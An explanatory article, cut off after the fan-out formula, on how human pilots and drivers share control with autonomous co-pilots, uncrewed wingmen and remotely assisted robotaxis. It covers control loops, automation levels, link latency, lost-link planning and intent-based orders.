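# How human pilots and autonomous co-pilots work together in real time, and what remains unsolved

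## What autonomous co-pilots and wingmen do

An autonomous co-pilot is an on-board system that performs or shares flying or driving tasks with a human in the vehicle. An uncrewed wingman is an aircraft without a crew that flies with a crewed aircraft and follows the orders of that aircraft's pilot. Machines have long taken over parts of a pilot's work. When Wiley Post flew around the world in the *Winnie Mae* in 1933, he had an autopilot that steadied the aircraft in pitch, roll and yaw. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* recounts how computers later replaced the navigator on airliners and, together with more reliable equipment, the flight engineer, leaving two pilots in the cockpit.

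The newer systems do work that used to need a pilot's judgement, such as choosing a path around a threat or working out how to carry out an order. The human still gives the orders, watches, and can take back control or overrule the system. Almost every difficulty in this arrangement depends on who is doing which part of the flying at a given moment, so those parts need to be separated first.

### The three loops of flying

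A control loop measures something, compares it with a target, acts to shrink the difference, and repeats. Flying an aircraft takes three nested loops. The innermost loop stabilises the aircraft, correcting for gusts within fractions of a second. The middle loop, called guidance, keeps the aircraft on a path over seconds to minutes. The outermost loop manages the mission over minutes to hours, including the destination, route, fuel and any decision to turn back.

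Each loop sets the target for the one inside it. Suppose an airliner is flying at 200 metres per second with a storm ahead, and the crew decides to pass to the right of it. This mission decision sets a guidance target, say a turn of 30 degrees at one degree per second. In a level turn, the bank angle φ follows from tan φ = Vω/g, where V is the speed, ω the turn rate in radians per second and g the acceleration of gravity. Here Vω/g is 200 × 0.0175 / 9.81, or about 0.36, so the wings must tilt by about 20 degrees. The stabilising loop holds that angle in rough air. If it makes twenty corrections a second, it makes 600 during the 30-second turn that carries out the crew's one decision.

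Designers usually make each control loop several times faster than the loop around it. The guidance loop can then work as if the aircraft reached each requested bank angle immediately. If the guidance and bank-control loops ran at similar speeds, new targets would arrive before the aircraft had reached the old ones, and it would weave from side to side along its path.

Stengel, an engineer at Princeton University, compared the layers with human cognition. He described inner-loop responses as reflexive, guidance and navigation as similar to practised procedures, and the outer functions as "declarative", meaning that they involve goals, plans and decisions. The analogy is loose, but it fits the order in which automation has advanced, from the inner loop outward. Stabilisation is easier to automate because it involves correcting a measurable error. Deciding whether to divert means weighing fuel,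 weather and perhaps a sick passenger, and nobody can list every case beforehand.

### Which loops each system takes over

| System | Stabilising | Guiding | Managing the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autopilot | Machine | Machine, to targets or a route the pilot enters | Pilot |
| Autonomous co-pilot | Machine or shared | Machine or shared | Pilot, except in some emergencies |
| Uncrewed wingman | Machine | Machine | Pilot of a crewed aircraft or another controller sets tasks |
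| Remotely supported driverless car | Machine | Machine | Fleet operator sends the car out; a distant human advises when it is stuck |
| Driver assistance | Machine steers, controls speed, or both | Driver | Driver |

A pilot who switches the autopilot off does not always regain control of the inner loop, which stabilises the aircraft. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues note in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that every electric vertical take-off aircraft now being designed has an indirect flight control system, in which the pilot's stick sends a request to a computer and the computer moves the control surfaces and rotors. Flying such an aircraft by hand can mean asking for a rate of climb, which is closer to guidance than to stabilisation.

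Autonomous co-pilots vary most in scope. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is among the narrowest. It briefly takes over flight control when it detects that a fighter is about to hit terrain, which requires only the two inner loops. An emergency landing system for a pilot who can no longer fly needs all three loops because it must choose an airport and reach it.

A wingman's two inner loops run on board for the whole flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* briefing, named after the service's wingman programme, describes these aircraft as "battle managed" in teams, not "flown". Who directs the aircraft also changes during a sortie. Maintenance staff launch it, air traffic control or the on-board autonomy directs it near the airfield, any of several crewed platforms may give it tactical commands, and command centres track it worldwide. The Air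 Force buys the mission software separately from the airframe, a division that roughly matches the one between the loops. One such pairing is an Anduril aircraft with software from Shield AI.

Cars with no driver on board work in one of two ways, which look the same from outside. In remote assistance, the car drives itself and a distant human gives advice. For example, a car might stop for an object that seems too large to drive over, and an assistant looking through its cameras might see an empty bag and tell it to proceed. In remote driving, the distant human steers and brakes in real time, so none of the driving is automated. In driver assistance, by contrast, a person sits at the wheel while the machine handles steering and speed, and the person remains responsible for noticing what the machine has missed.

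### Automation, autonomy and the human's place

Tokadlı and Dorneich, in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies*, make the usual distinction between automation and autonomy. An automated system does what it was programmed to do and takes no independent action, while an autonomous system can set goals, learn, and respond to situations with little or no human direction. Their example of automation is a car's speed control, which a driver switches on and then has to watch. Their example of autonomy is a truck convoy in which a human drives the lead vehicle and a machine drives the follower. The follower receives data from the leader, but the data arrive late and the two trucks face different traffic, so the machine has to make driving decisions of its own.

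The main standard for driving automation avoids the word "autonomous" on the grounds that even the most advanced system runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands, and that a system that depends on outside communication is better described as cooperative. By that test, no wingman is autonomous, because its purpose is to take orders. It seems more useful to apply the word to each function separately, since a wingman may have wide freedom to choose its manoeuvres but none to choose its target.

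The word "teammate" raises a similar problem. Shively and colleagues argued in 2018 that automation had advanced far enough for people to treat it as a teammate, by which they meant that humans and machines would try ideas on each other, back each other up when a problem looms, and keep each other informed. Tokadlı and Dorneich judged in 2023 that existing systems, though highly capable, fell short of this. Neogi and colleagues said much the same in 2025, and added that US airworthiness rules require cockpit equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene. Regulators wrote those rules for an aircraft that is the tool of a responsible pilot, so a machine that adapts and takes initiative fits them less well, even though it is a more useful partner.

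Systems also differ in what the human does. Under direct control, the operator supplies the steering inputs. The extreme case is pure remote control, in which the vehicle "takes no initiative" and depends on continuous or nearly continuous human input, as the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) defines it. Under supervisory control, the operator sets goals and watches while a machine makes the rapid control corrections. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, developed the idea for undersea work, where vehicles with mechanical arms were beginning to do jobs that had needed divers. Their *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) examined how well operators perform as the computer's share of the searching and handling grows. The U.S. Air Force draws the same contrast between its older remotely piloted aircraft,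 which crews control directly, and its wingmen, which receive "intent-based commands and monitoring".

There are two levels of human supervision. A human *in the loop* must act or approve before the machine proceeds, while a human *on the loop* can intervene but the machine doesn't wait for them. The usefulness of being on the loop depends on how much time the human has to intervene. Suppose a system announces an action and carries it out five seconds later unless someone objects. An operator who is already watching and needs three seconds to decide can stop it. An operator who is busy with another aircraft and takes four seconds to notice the message will decide too late, even though both operators are formally on the loop.

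Describing a pilot as "in the loop" or "on the loop" means little without specifying which loop. A pilot directing an autonomous wingman might have to approve the release of a weapon and might be free to interrupt a manoeuvre, but has no part in keeping the aircraft stable. That pilot is in the loop for weapon release, on the loop for manoeuvres and out of the loop for stability.

### Levels of automation and the dispute over them

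The best-known scale for dividing work between human and computer is Sheridan and Verplank's, which has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Moving from level 5 to level 6 therefore takes the human from in the loop to on the loop. From level 7 the computer acts first. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own logic calls for a report at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing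 an action and carrying it out, so a wingman could rate high on sensing and low on the use of weapons.

For cars the standard scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gave its levels names such as "partial" (Level 2) and "conditional" (Level 3) driving automation, which tell a driver rather little. SAE's September 2026 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* has plainer descriptions, with a warning that these are not the formal definitions:

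- **Level 0:** no driving automation.
- **Level 1:** support for steering or speed, under the driver's continual supervision.
- **Level 2:** support for both, under the same supervision.
- **Level 3:** automated driving under defined conditions, with a human who must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction.
- **Level 4:** automated driving under defined conditions, with no human needed to mitigate risk.
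- **Level 5:** automated driving wherever humans can drive.

An SAE level applies to the feature that is engaged, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. The level describes the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does. A driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control still counts as the driver. Automatic emergency braking falls outside Levels 1 to 5 because it intervenes only for a moment and does not take on part of the driving for a sustained period. A similar scale for aircraft would exclude a fighter's ground collision avoidance for the same reason, even though it acts at the most dangerous moment of the flight.

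The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises deeper criticisms of such scales: they lack scientific grounding and practical use, fix the division of work in advance, and treat humans and machines as interchangeable, as if a task could move from one to the other without changing anything else. Neogi and colleagues similarly criticise lists of what humans and machines each do better, because such lists direct attention to the human *or* the machine and away from how the two work together. They give the example of an automatic hover mode proposed for electric aircraft that are hard to control as they slow from winged to vertical flight. Depending on how the mode engages, the pilot may have to keep checking the displays to know what the automation is doing, a task that did not exist before the automation was added.

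The human-factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley defended the scales in separate papers in 2018. According to the National Academies report, they argued that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning by setting out the ways human and machine can share a function, and that they let researchers measure systematically how automation affects awareness, workload and performance. They also argued that the level of automation can and does change during operation, and that anyone who builds an automated system has to decide who does what, with or without a scale.

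The third reply largely answers the charge of rigidity, because a scale can describe both systems that change the level themselves (adaptive automation) and systems that leave the change to the operator (adaptable automation). The second reply has experimental support, and the scale has some scientific use because researchers can test its intermediate levels and find that they fall short. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) was an early attempt to move beyond all-or-nothing allocation and test whether intermediate levels keep operators involved. According to the National Academies' review of this line of research, intermediate levels give people a better grasp of the situation than full automation, but generally not enough to solve the problems they have when they must take back control.

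The criticism that levels of automation treat humans and machines as interchangeable is partly right. Parasuraman and his co-authors, who used the ten levels, wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can bring new demands for coordination. But a level specifies only who acts, not what the other party needs to know, or how quickly, for the two to work together.

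### The position in December 2026

Prototype wingmen were flying in the United States with mission software from Shield AI, RTX and Anduril, and an F-22 fighter had taken part in a teaming flight in October. Large airliners still had two pilots, and a European study of reduced crews could not show that, with today's cockpits, having one pilot at the controls during cruise would be as safe as having two. Emergency systems in regular service included ground collision avoidance in US fighters and automatic landing in some light aircraft. For cars, *Automated driving global code greenlit* (China Daily, 2026) reported that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was approved in June, and *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (China Daily, 2026) reported a mandatory Chinese safety standard in August.

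## Delay and lost contact

A pilot in the cockpit sees the horizon tilt and feels the aircraft respond to the stick almost at once. A remote operator works through a data link, which delays both the picture and the commands. The harm depends on which of the three loops of flying passes through the link. A half-second delay hardly affects a decision about fuel or destination, but it can make an aircraft impossible to fly by hand.

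### Latency, and what people confuse with it

Latency is the time between an event or command and its effect at the other end of the loop. Published figures are hard to compare because they cover different parts of that loop. One-way latency is the time a message takes to travel in one direction, and round-trip latency also includes the reply. Glass-to-glass latency runs from the camera's lens to the operator's screen, so it includes delays from the camera and video processing as well as the link.

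Jitter is variation in latency. If most video frames take 50 milliseconds (ms) to arrive but some take 140, the receiver can remove the jitter by holding every frame until 140 ms after it was sent, which makes all of them as late as the slowest. Removing jitter can be worth the added delay. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis of ITS-G5 and Cellular* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which remote control tolerated small, steady delays better than highly variable ones.

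Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second, and it affects latency mainly when it is scarce. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) sent compressed images averaging 20.8 kilobits at 1,376 kilobits per second, so an average image took about 15 ms to send. Their largest images, at 50 kilobits, would have taken 36 ms. More bandwidth would cut those times, but not the time a signal takes to travel to a satellite.

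Data are stale when they are too old for their intended use, which can happen even over a fast link. If a wingman reports its position every five seconds over a link with 0.1 seconds of latency, the position on the pilot's display can be 5.1 seconds old. Human reaction time is a separate delay that a faster link does not reduce.

### A latency budget

A latency budget lists every stage of the loop with its delay. Provost and colleagues drew one up for a car in a Luxembourg car park, which they steered from a nearby building over commercial mobile networks. Motion sensors on the two steering wheels timed the command. A lamp in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's screen timed the picture. These are their average figures for 5G:

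| Stage | Delay (ms) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Camera captures and delivers an image | 120 | Estimate by subtraction |
| Car prepares and compresses it | 39 | Frame interval plus timed processing |
| Network carries it to the operator | 15 | Image size divided by data rate |
| Operator's computer decodes it | 11 | Timed processing |
| Screen shows it | 8 | Average wait at 60 frames per second |
| Operator perceives, decides and moves | Excluded | |
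| Steering wheel registers the movement | 5 | Estimate from data packets |
| Software at both ends handles the command | 20 | Update interval |
| Network carries it to the car | 10 | Captured data packets |
| Car's steering responds | 270 | Estimate by subtraction |
| **Total without the operator** | **about 500** | |

The network contributes only about 25 of the 500 ms, so improving it helps little. Moving from 4G to 5G reduced the median total from 516 to 498 ms. The camera and the steering together account for almost 400 ms, but these estimates are the least certain because the team obtained them by subtracting everything else from the total. The car was also stationary, and parked tyres resist turning more than rolling ones, so the steering might respond faster when the car is moving.

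The communication link can account for a larger share of the total delay in an aircraft than in this car, because a modern aircraft's actuators move its control surfaces much faster than the car's motor turned its steering. The share can be larger still when the signal goes through a distant satellite.

### Radio, mobile and satellite links

A radio signal travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so distance adds very little delay to a direct line-of-sight link. In Modena, Cauchi and colleagues sent the same video packets from a moving vehicle by short-range roadside radio and by 5G. The roadside radio copy arrived first in 96.7% of the comparisons, but 5G filled gaps in the roadside radio's coverage.

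Much of the delay in a mobile network arises beyond the radio mast. *5G Network Architecture and Configuration Choices to Support Teleoperated Driving at Scale* (2026) attributes the delay to the radio, the transport network and the core network, and notes that connecting the core network to the control centre over the internet makes latency higher and more variable. Hosting the control centre inside the mobile operator's network avoids that internet connection.

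The delay over a satellite link depends mostly on the satellite's orbit. A geostationary satellite is 35,786 kilometres up, so a signal takes about 240 ms to reach it and come back down. A picture and the command that follows it each make that trip, which adds up to about 480 ms, not including delays in the equipment. The trip up and down takes about 4 ms for a satellite at 550 kilometres, the height of many of SpaceX's Starlink satellites.

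For *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*, Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) flew drones with Starlink and mobile network equipment over rural areas of the United States. On Starlink, 95% of round trips took less than 50 ms, while on the mobile network only 80% took less than 150 ms. Flying higher gave the drone a stronger mobile signal, but its connection switched between cells three or four times as often because it had many masts in view. Slightly more than half of these switches shortened the round trip, but the worst lengthened it by 275 ms, twice the largest reduction.

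Starlink's latency is typically low but spikes at regular intervals. In *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026), Casparsen, Jakobsen and colleagues sent 500 test messages a second from Aalborg and found disturbances every 15 seconds, which they attribute to the network's scheduled reconfigurations. At the start of each 15-second period, latency rose to an average peak of 74 ms above the mean, and the disturbance lasted about 140 ms. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026), which tested an antenna mounted on a drone, reports round-trip latency spikes of up to 140 ms about every 13 seconds, along with occasional lost packets. Casparsen and colleagues suggest that, because the spikes are regular, a vehicle could slow down or change links in advance.

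Banking is harder to plan for. When Chintareddy and colleagues tilted a Starlink antenna on the ground 60 degrees to the south, the round-trip delay exceeded 800 ms and the data rate fell almost to zero. Other tilts affected the link far less. So an aircraft with a fixed antenna could lose its link during a hard turn.

### Why delay destabilises manual control

Duane McRuer, an American control engineer, and his colleagues found that pilots adapt their behaviour to the aircraft they are flying, so pilot and aircraft together act like one fairly simple system. In McRuer's crossover model of that system, the error shrinks at a rate equal to ω times what the error was τ seconds earlier. The crossover frequency, ω, measures how briskly the pilot corrects, in radians per second, and τ is the total delay in seconds.

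Imagine an error that swings from side to side. A correction takes time to build up, which puts its effect a quarter of a cycle, or 90°, behind the error. Delay puts it further behind. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, or 180°, each correction pushes the aircraft in the direction it is already swinging. The phase margin is the lag still in hand before that happens:

phase margin = 90° − 57.3·ω·τ

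The factor 57.3 converts radians to degrees. A pilot with ω = 2 and τ = 0.3 has a comfortable margin of about 56°. A link that adds 0.5 seconds brings τ to 0.8 and the margin to about −2°, so the swings grow. The operator must slow to ω = 0.75 to recover the old margin. A swing at ω = 2 takes about three seconds, and one at 0.75 takes more than eight. Disturbances between those two speeds, which a pilot on board would have corrected, now go mostly uncorrected.

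The half-second delay in this example is that of the Luxembourg car. At ω = 2 rad/s, it reduces the phase margin by 57°, and the mobile network accounts for less than 3° of that.

The model fits an operator who continuously corrects a displayed error. It fits less well when the operator can see what is coming, as when a driver sees a bend and steers early. The limit it sets does not apply to every kind of remote control, since people can control a machine without correcting it continuously.

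### Experiments with delayed control

At MIT in the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied people who operated a mechanical hand through a delay of a few seconds. The operators made a small movement, waited to see its result, and then made the next one. This move-and-wait strategy keeps control stable because operators don't act on outdated information, but it adds a full delay for every movement, so a task with eight movements and a three-second delay takes 24 seconds longer. A mechanical hand stays still during the wait, whereas an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second travels 750 metres during each three-second delay.

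More recent experiments use shorter delays, and people respond by slowing down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants drove a mobile robot with several different delays. They drove more slowly as the delay rose, and their accuracy first worsened significantly between 200 and 300 ms, which the paper treats as the critical threshold. The statistics imply only about ten participants, so a larger group might have revealed a loss of accuracy at a shorter delay.

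Other thresholds differ widely. Provost and colleagues quote a study of multiplayer games in which performance began to suffer at 100 ms and became unacceptable at 500 ms, and another source that recommends a maximum of 170 ms. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous.

In the crossover model, the amount of added delay an operator can tolerate depends on the task, so a single limit is unlikely to emerge. Suppose an operator with a personal delay of 0.3 seconds wants a phase margin of at least 45°. A slow task at ω = 1 allows almost 0.5 seconds of added delay, while a faster one at ω = 2 allows less than 0.1. Vehicle speed also affects how much delay is acceptable. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured an average glass-to-glass latency of 202 ms, in which a car at 30 kilometres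 per hour travels 1.7 metres, and concluded that remote driving could be safe below 20 kilometres per hour.

Machines that steer using delayed camera images have the same difficulty. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) simulated camera-based lane keeping and found that performance did not decline in proportion to the delay. A shrinking phase margin would produce this pattern, because oscillations stay modest until the margin is nearly gone.

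Software is a poor substitute for a human driver in such tests, though. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) first used a simple controller as the driver, then added human trials because the controller could not predict or adapt as people do. Those trials compared a neural-network aid with direct control over a real wireless link, which had a delay of about 100 ms to the vehicle and 300 ms back. The researchers then raised the delay to the vehicle to as much as 500 ms.

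### Predictive displays and control on board

A predictive display hides part of the delay from the operator. A computer at the operator's end immediately applies each command to a model of the vehicle and draws the expected result, for instance as an outline ahead of the vehicle in the delayed video. The operator steers the outline and sees it respond without waiting for the link.

The method works only as well as its model. The model can represent the operator's own vehicle accurately in calm conditions, but the operator sees the effect of a gust or an icy patch only after the full delay. Other people's decisions are even harder to predict. Suppose a display extrapolates another aircraft's position from its last known speed and direction, and that aircraft has just begun a 5 g turn. The error grows as half the acceleration times the square of the elapsed time, reaching about 25 metres after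 one second and about 220 metres after three.

The more thorough remedy is to move the fast control loops on board. The vehicle stabilises and guides itself, and the operator sends intent-based commands, which specify a task and its limits but leave the manoeuvres to the machine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* describes an example in which a pilot in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to send tactical commands through a low-orbit satellite to an MQ-20 drone in flight. The drone sent back its position, altitude and velocity. The link's latency did not affect the drone's stability because nobody was steering it through the satellite.

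Delay can affect whether an order still makes sense when it arrives. Suppose a wingman's display data are two seconds old, the pilot takes four seconds to decide and enter an order, and the order takes one more second to reach the wingman. The order is then based on where the aircraft were seven seconds earlier. At 250 metres per second, the wingman has flown 1,750 metres in that time, and an order to pass to the right of another aircraft may now lead it into that aircraft's path.

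Designers can give each order an expiry time or attach a condition such as "only if the route is clear". Both help with changes that somebody foresaw. If the expiry time is too short for the link, the wingman discards good orders whenever the connection is poor, which is when the pilot has the fewest chances to repeat them. On-board control solves the stability problem, but there is no general method for recognising that an order has lost its purpose.

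### When contact fails

In the lost-link state, the operator and vehicle can no longer exchange data. The vehicle usually detects this by watching for a regular message from the operator's station and starting a timer when one fails to arrive. The time limit is a compromise between false alarms and slow reactions. With a limit of 100 ms, Starlink's reconfigurations could trigger a false alarm up to four times a minute, while a limit of ten seconds would let a fast aircraft fly 2.5 kilometres before it reacted.

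An aeroplane can't pull over like a car when it loses its link, so its crew loads a lost-link plan beforehand. The aircraft might hold its course for a short time, circle at an agreed point in case the link returns, and then fly a set route to a landing site. Air traffic controllers need to know the plan so they can clear other aircraft out of its way. In the United States, an uncrewed aircraft can signal a lost link by setting its transponder to code 7400. The crew must also keep the plan current, because a route that was clear at take-off may cross a storm an hour later. When the link returns, the operator needs time to catch up before giving orders again.

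An adversary can deliberately break the link by jamming it, which means transmitting noise that drowns out the real signal. Designers counter jamming with directional antennas and radios that hop between frequencies. If jamming succeeds anyway, the aircraft follows its lost-link plan. An adversary who has learned the plan could therefore use jamming to send the aircraft home, so a military plan needs to be harder to predict than a civil one.

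Spoofing replaces the real signal with a false one that the receiver accepts. Cryptographic authentication lets a vehicle reject commands from unauthorized senders, and time stamps let it reject genuine commands that an adversary has recorded and resent. False navigation signals are harder to guard against because ordinary civil satellite navigation is open to everyone. An aircraft can compare its satellite position with its own motion sensors, which need no outside signal but drift over time. If its lost-link plan relies on satellite navigation alone, the aircraft could fly to the wrong place without detecting the error.

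In *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025) extend the problem to everything a wingman senses. They describe a Chinese strategy to "hide the real and inject the false", and ask how anyone could train a machine to treat its inputs as possibly false. Data validity checks would help, but an adversary who discovers a standard check can learn to pass it.

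Civil standards cover the more ordinary failures. The International Civil Aviation Organization and RTCA, a US body that develops aviation standards, describe a command link's required performance by four properties. Transaction time is the longest an exchange may take. Continuity is the probability that an exchange, once begun, finishes in that time. Availability is the probability that the link is working when the operator needs it, and integrity limits the chance of an undetected error. All four are necessary because availability, for example, doesn't determine how long each outage lasts. At 99.9% availability, the link can be out for 3.6 seconds per hour, which could be 36 harmless gaps of a tenth of a second or a single gap just before landing.

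Chintareddy and colleagues write that mobile networks have struggled in field tests to meet a requirement of 99.9% reliability with a one-way delay below 100 ms. On their own mobile link, one round trip in five took 150 ms or more, which suggests why. Even a link that met the requirement would limit only the network's share of the delay. The Luxembourg car's network took 10 to 15 ms in each direction, but the operator still had half a second of delay.

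### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Most driverless taxi operators, by contrast, keep humans out of the fast control loops entirely. In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven US companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's staff can advise its driverless trucks but cannot drive them, and that a truck whose request went unanswered would perform a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The table combines the companies' letters with figures that Markey's office obtained through follow-up questions.

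| Company | Typical one-way latency (ms) | Worst case (ms) | Most that remote staff may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 | Approve or suggest driving choices |
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | Not given | Advise; prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given | Give limited, structured input |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Not given | Approve a plan or suggest another path |
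| Zoox | Not given | 333 | Assess a scene or suggest a path |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | Give information or advice |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Drive the car at up to 10 mph |

Waymo's *Advice not control* compares its latency to the blink of an eye. In its letter to Markey, the company also argues that network distance matters much more than physical distance, since its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replies that the overseas figure undermines this. The office has a point, because light takes about 55 ms to travel through 11,000 kilometres of optical fibre, roughly the distance from California to the Philippines, and that is more than half of the extra 100 ms of overseas latency.

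But those 100 ms matter little for advice. A Waymo car waits seconds for an answer, presumably mostly while a person looks and decides. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and, according to the company, usually resolves the question before the human replies. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

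Tesla is the exception because its staff may drive the car remotely. Its letter describes remote driving as a last resort that begins from a standstill, after staff check the connection. At the 10 mph limit, a car covers about 2.2 metres in half a second, a short distance that could still matter beside a pedestrian or a parked car. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that one of Tesla's crash reports to the US road safety regulator concerned a collision classified as involving a remote operator. The classification alone does not show that delay caused the collision.

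All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that a car would not act on guidance based on outdated images if it conflicted with actual conditions, and May Mobility said that its system blocks expired commands. These are sensible protections when the car can detect an obstacle itself, but they are weaker when it requests help because it cannot assess the situation.

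That happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked an assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. Markey's office wondered whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information. The preliminary account does not attribute the error to delay, and a delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to explain it, because the car was standing still and the bus kept its stop arms extended. More probably, the assistant misjudged a current picture and the car had no better information with which to overrule the answer.

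## Giving orders by intent, and how many vehicles one person can direct

An intent-based command spares the pilot from steering a wingman, but the pilot still has to decide how much to leave to the machine.

A pilot might want a wingman to look for a ship in an area of sea 30 kilometres long and 20 wide, close to a missile battery on the coast. In remote piloting, the pilot steers the wingman throughout the search. In waypoint control, the pilot enters a list of points and the wingman flies from one to the next. If its camera covers a strip 4 kilometres wide, the search needs five parallel tracks, and so at least ten points. An intent-based command could be one sentence, such as "Search this area and stay outside that ring", where the ring marks the missiles' range. A fully independent aircraft would choose where to search without an order.

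As long as nothing changes, a wingman flies much the same path whether its orders give waypoints or intent. But if a storm covers one of the tracks, a wingman that has only a list of points can follow the list or stop, while one ordered to search can fly the other tracks first and come back to the one it skipped.

### What the order leaves out

The machine must first convert the order into a path. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, a half-turn carries the wingman about 8 kilometres sideways. The tracks are only 4 kilometres apart, so it cannot turn directly from one onto the next, but it can fly them in the sequence 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The tracks take twelve and a half minutes and the turns almost five more. The path also needs a margin around the ring. If the ring's radius is 10 kilometres and the wingman is heading straight for its centre, the turn has to begin about 3.5 kilometres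 before the edge.

A computer handles such geometry well. Setting priorities is harder, because parts of the order can conflict. If some of the search area lies inside the ring, the wingman cannot search the whole area and also stay outside the ring. A sensible default is to stay outside and search the rest, but a pilot hunting a ship that is about to fire might want the whole area searched, even if the wingman has to enter the ring.

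The order also doesn't specify when the wingman should report. A wingman that reports every possible ship could interrupt the pilot dozens of times, while one that reports only at the end could deliver its most important news 17 minutes late. The wingman also needs rules for when to refuse. With fuel for only 12 minutes of searching, it could decline the order, ask for a smaller area or search as much as it can. Searching only part of the area is dangerous if the pilot believes the wingman has covered all of it.

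Human pilots settle most of these matters through training and a briefing before take-off. In *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming*, Penney (2022) therefore recommended that developers model wingmen on human formations, whose procedures have grown out of decades of flying. Penney argued that developers had focused on taking the human out of the machine and neglected how the two would work together.

### Playbooks

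Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, and Raja Parasuraman, who co-wrote the 2000 model of automation levels, proposed a way to keep orders short while leaving less unspecified. In their playbook approach, the operator and the machine share a library of named tasks, called plays as in sports. Each play has known parts, which divide into smaller ones. An "area search" might consist of a route to the area, a search pattern, a rule for reporting and a route out.

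The operator can call the play by name, mark the area, and leave the rest to the machine. The operator can also fix one part of the plan, such as by telling the wingman to start in the north, without planning the others. The machine then works out a plan that follows those instructions, or reports that no such plan exists. The playbook is a form of adaptable automation because the operator chooses how much to delegate each time.

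The names matter because a precise order can take longer to compose than the task is worth. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the operator would be worse off. They recommend that operators specify what the robot should do in the physical world and that the interface translate this into control values.

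US wingman developers seem to be building something similar. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes a company release that calls the drone's autonomy "skills based", which suggests a set of ready-made behaviours. Cantwell (2026) reports in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* that the Air Force unit experimenting with wingmen treats their mission software like a student pilot, requiring it to hold position and avoid traffic before it moves on to complex tactics.

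A playbook covers only the situations its designers foresaw. When no play fits, the operator must build an order from smaller pieces, which takes longer. Penney wanted pilots to be able to adjust their control over wingmen, especially when the situation is confusing and their workload is high. A playbook lets pilots do this, but they have the least time for it when their workload is high.

### When the letter and the purpose come apart

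The missile battery in the example may be mobile. At 40 kilometres per hour, it can travel 10 kilometres in 15 minutes, less time than the search takes, but the ring stays where the pilot drew it. A wingman that follows its order literally would then avoid a stretch of empty coast and fly within range of the missiles.

One fix is to tie the ring to the battery, so that the ring moves when the wingman's sensors detect that the battery has moved. This works if the missiles were the only reason for the ring. If the ring also kept the wingman out of another country's airspace, moving it could send the wingman across the border. The pilot could give a reason for every limit, but that would lengthen each order, and people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them.

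A more cautious rule lets the machine add limits but not remove them without the pilot's consent. The wingman would avoid both the old ring and the new one, and search what was left. This is probably the best default, because its usual drawback is a less complete search. It still fails if the two rings together block the way home, or if the pilot was relying on the wingman to watch the strip of sea it has just left. The wingman then has to query the pilot, who has to be free to answer. The time these exchanges take limits how many wingmen one pilot can direct.

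### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is Olsen and Goodrich's term for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

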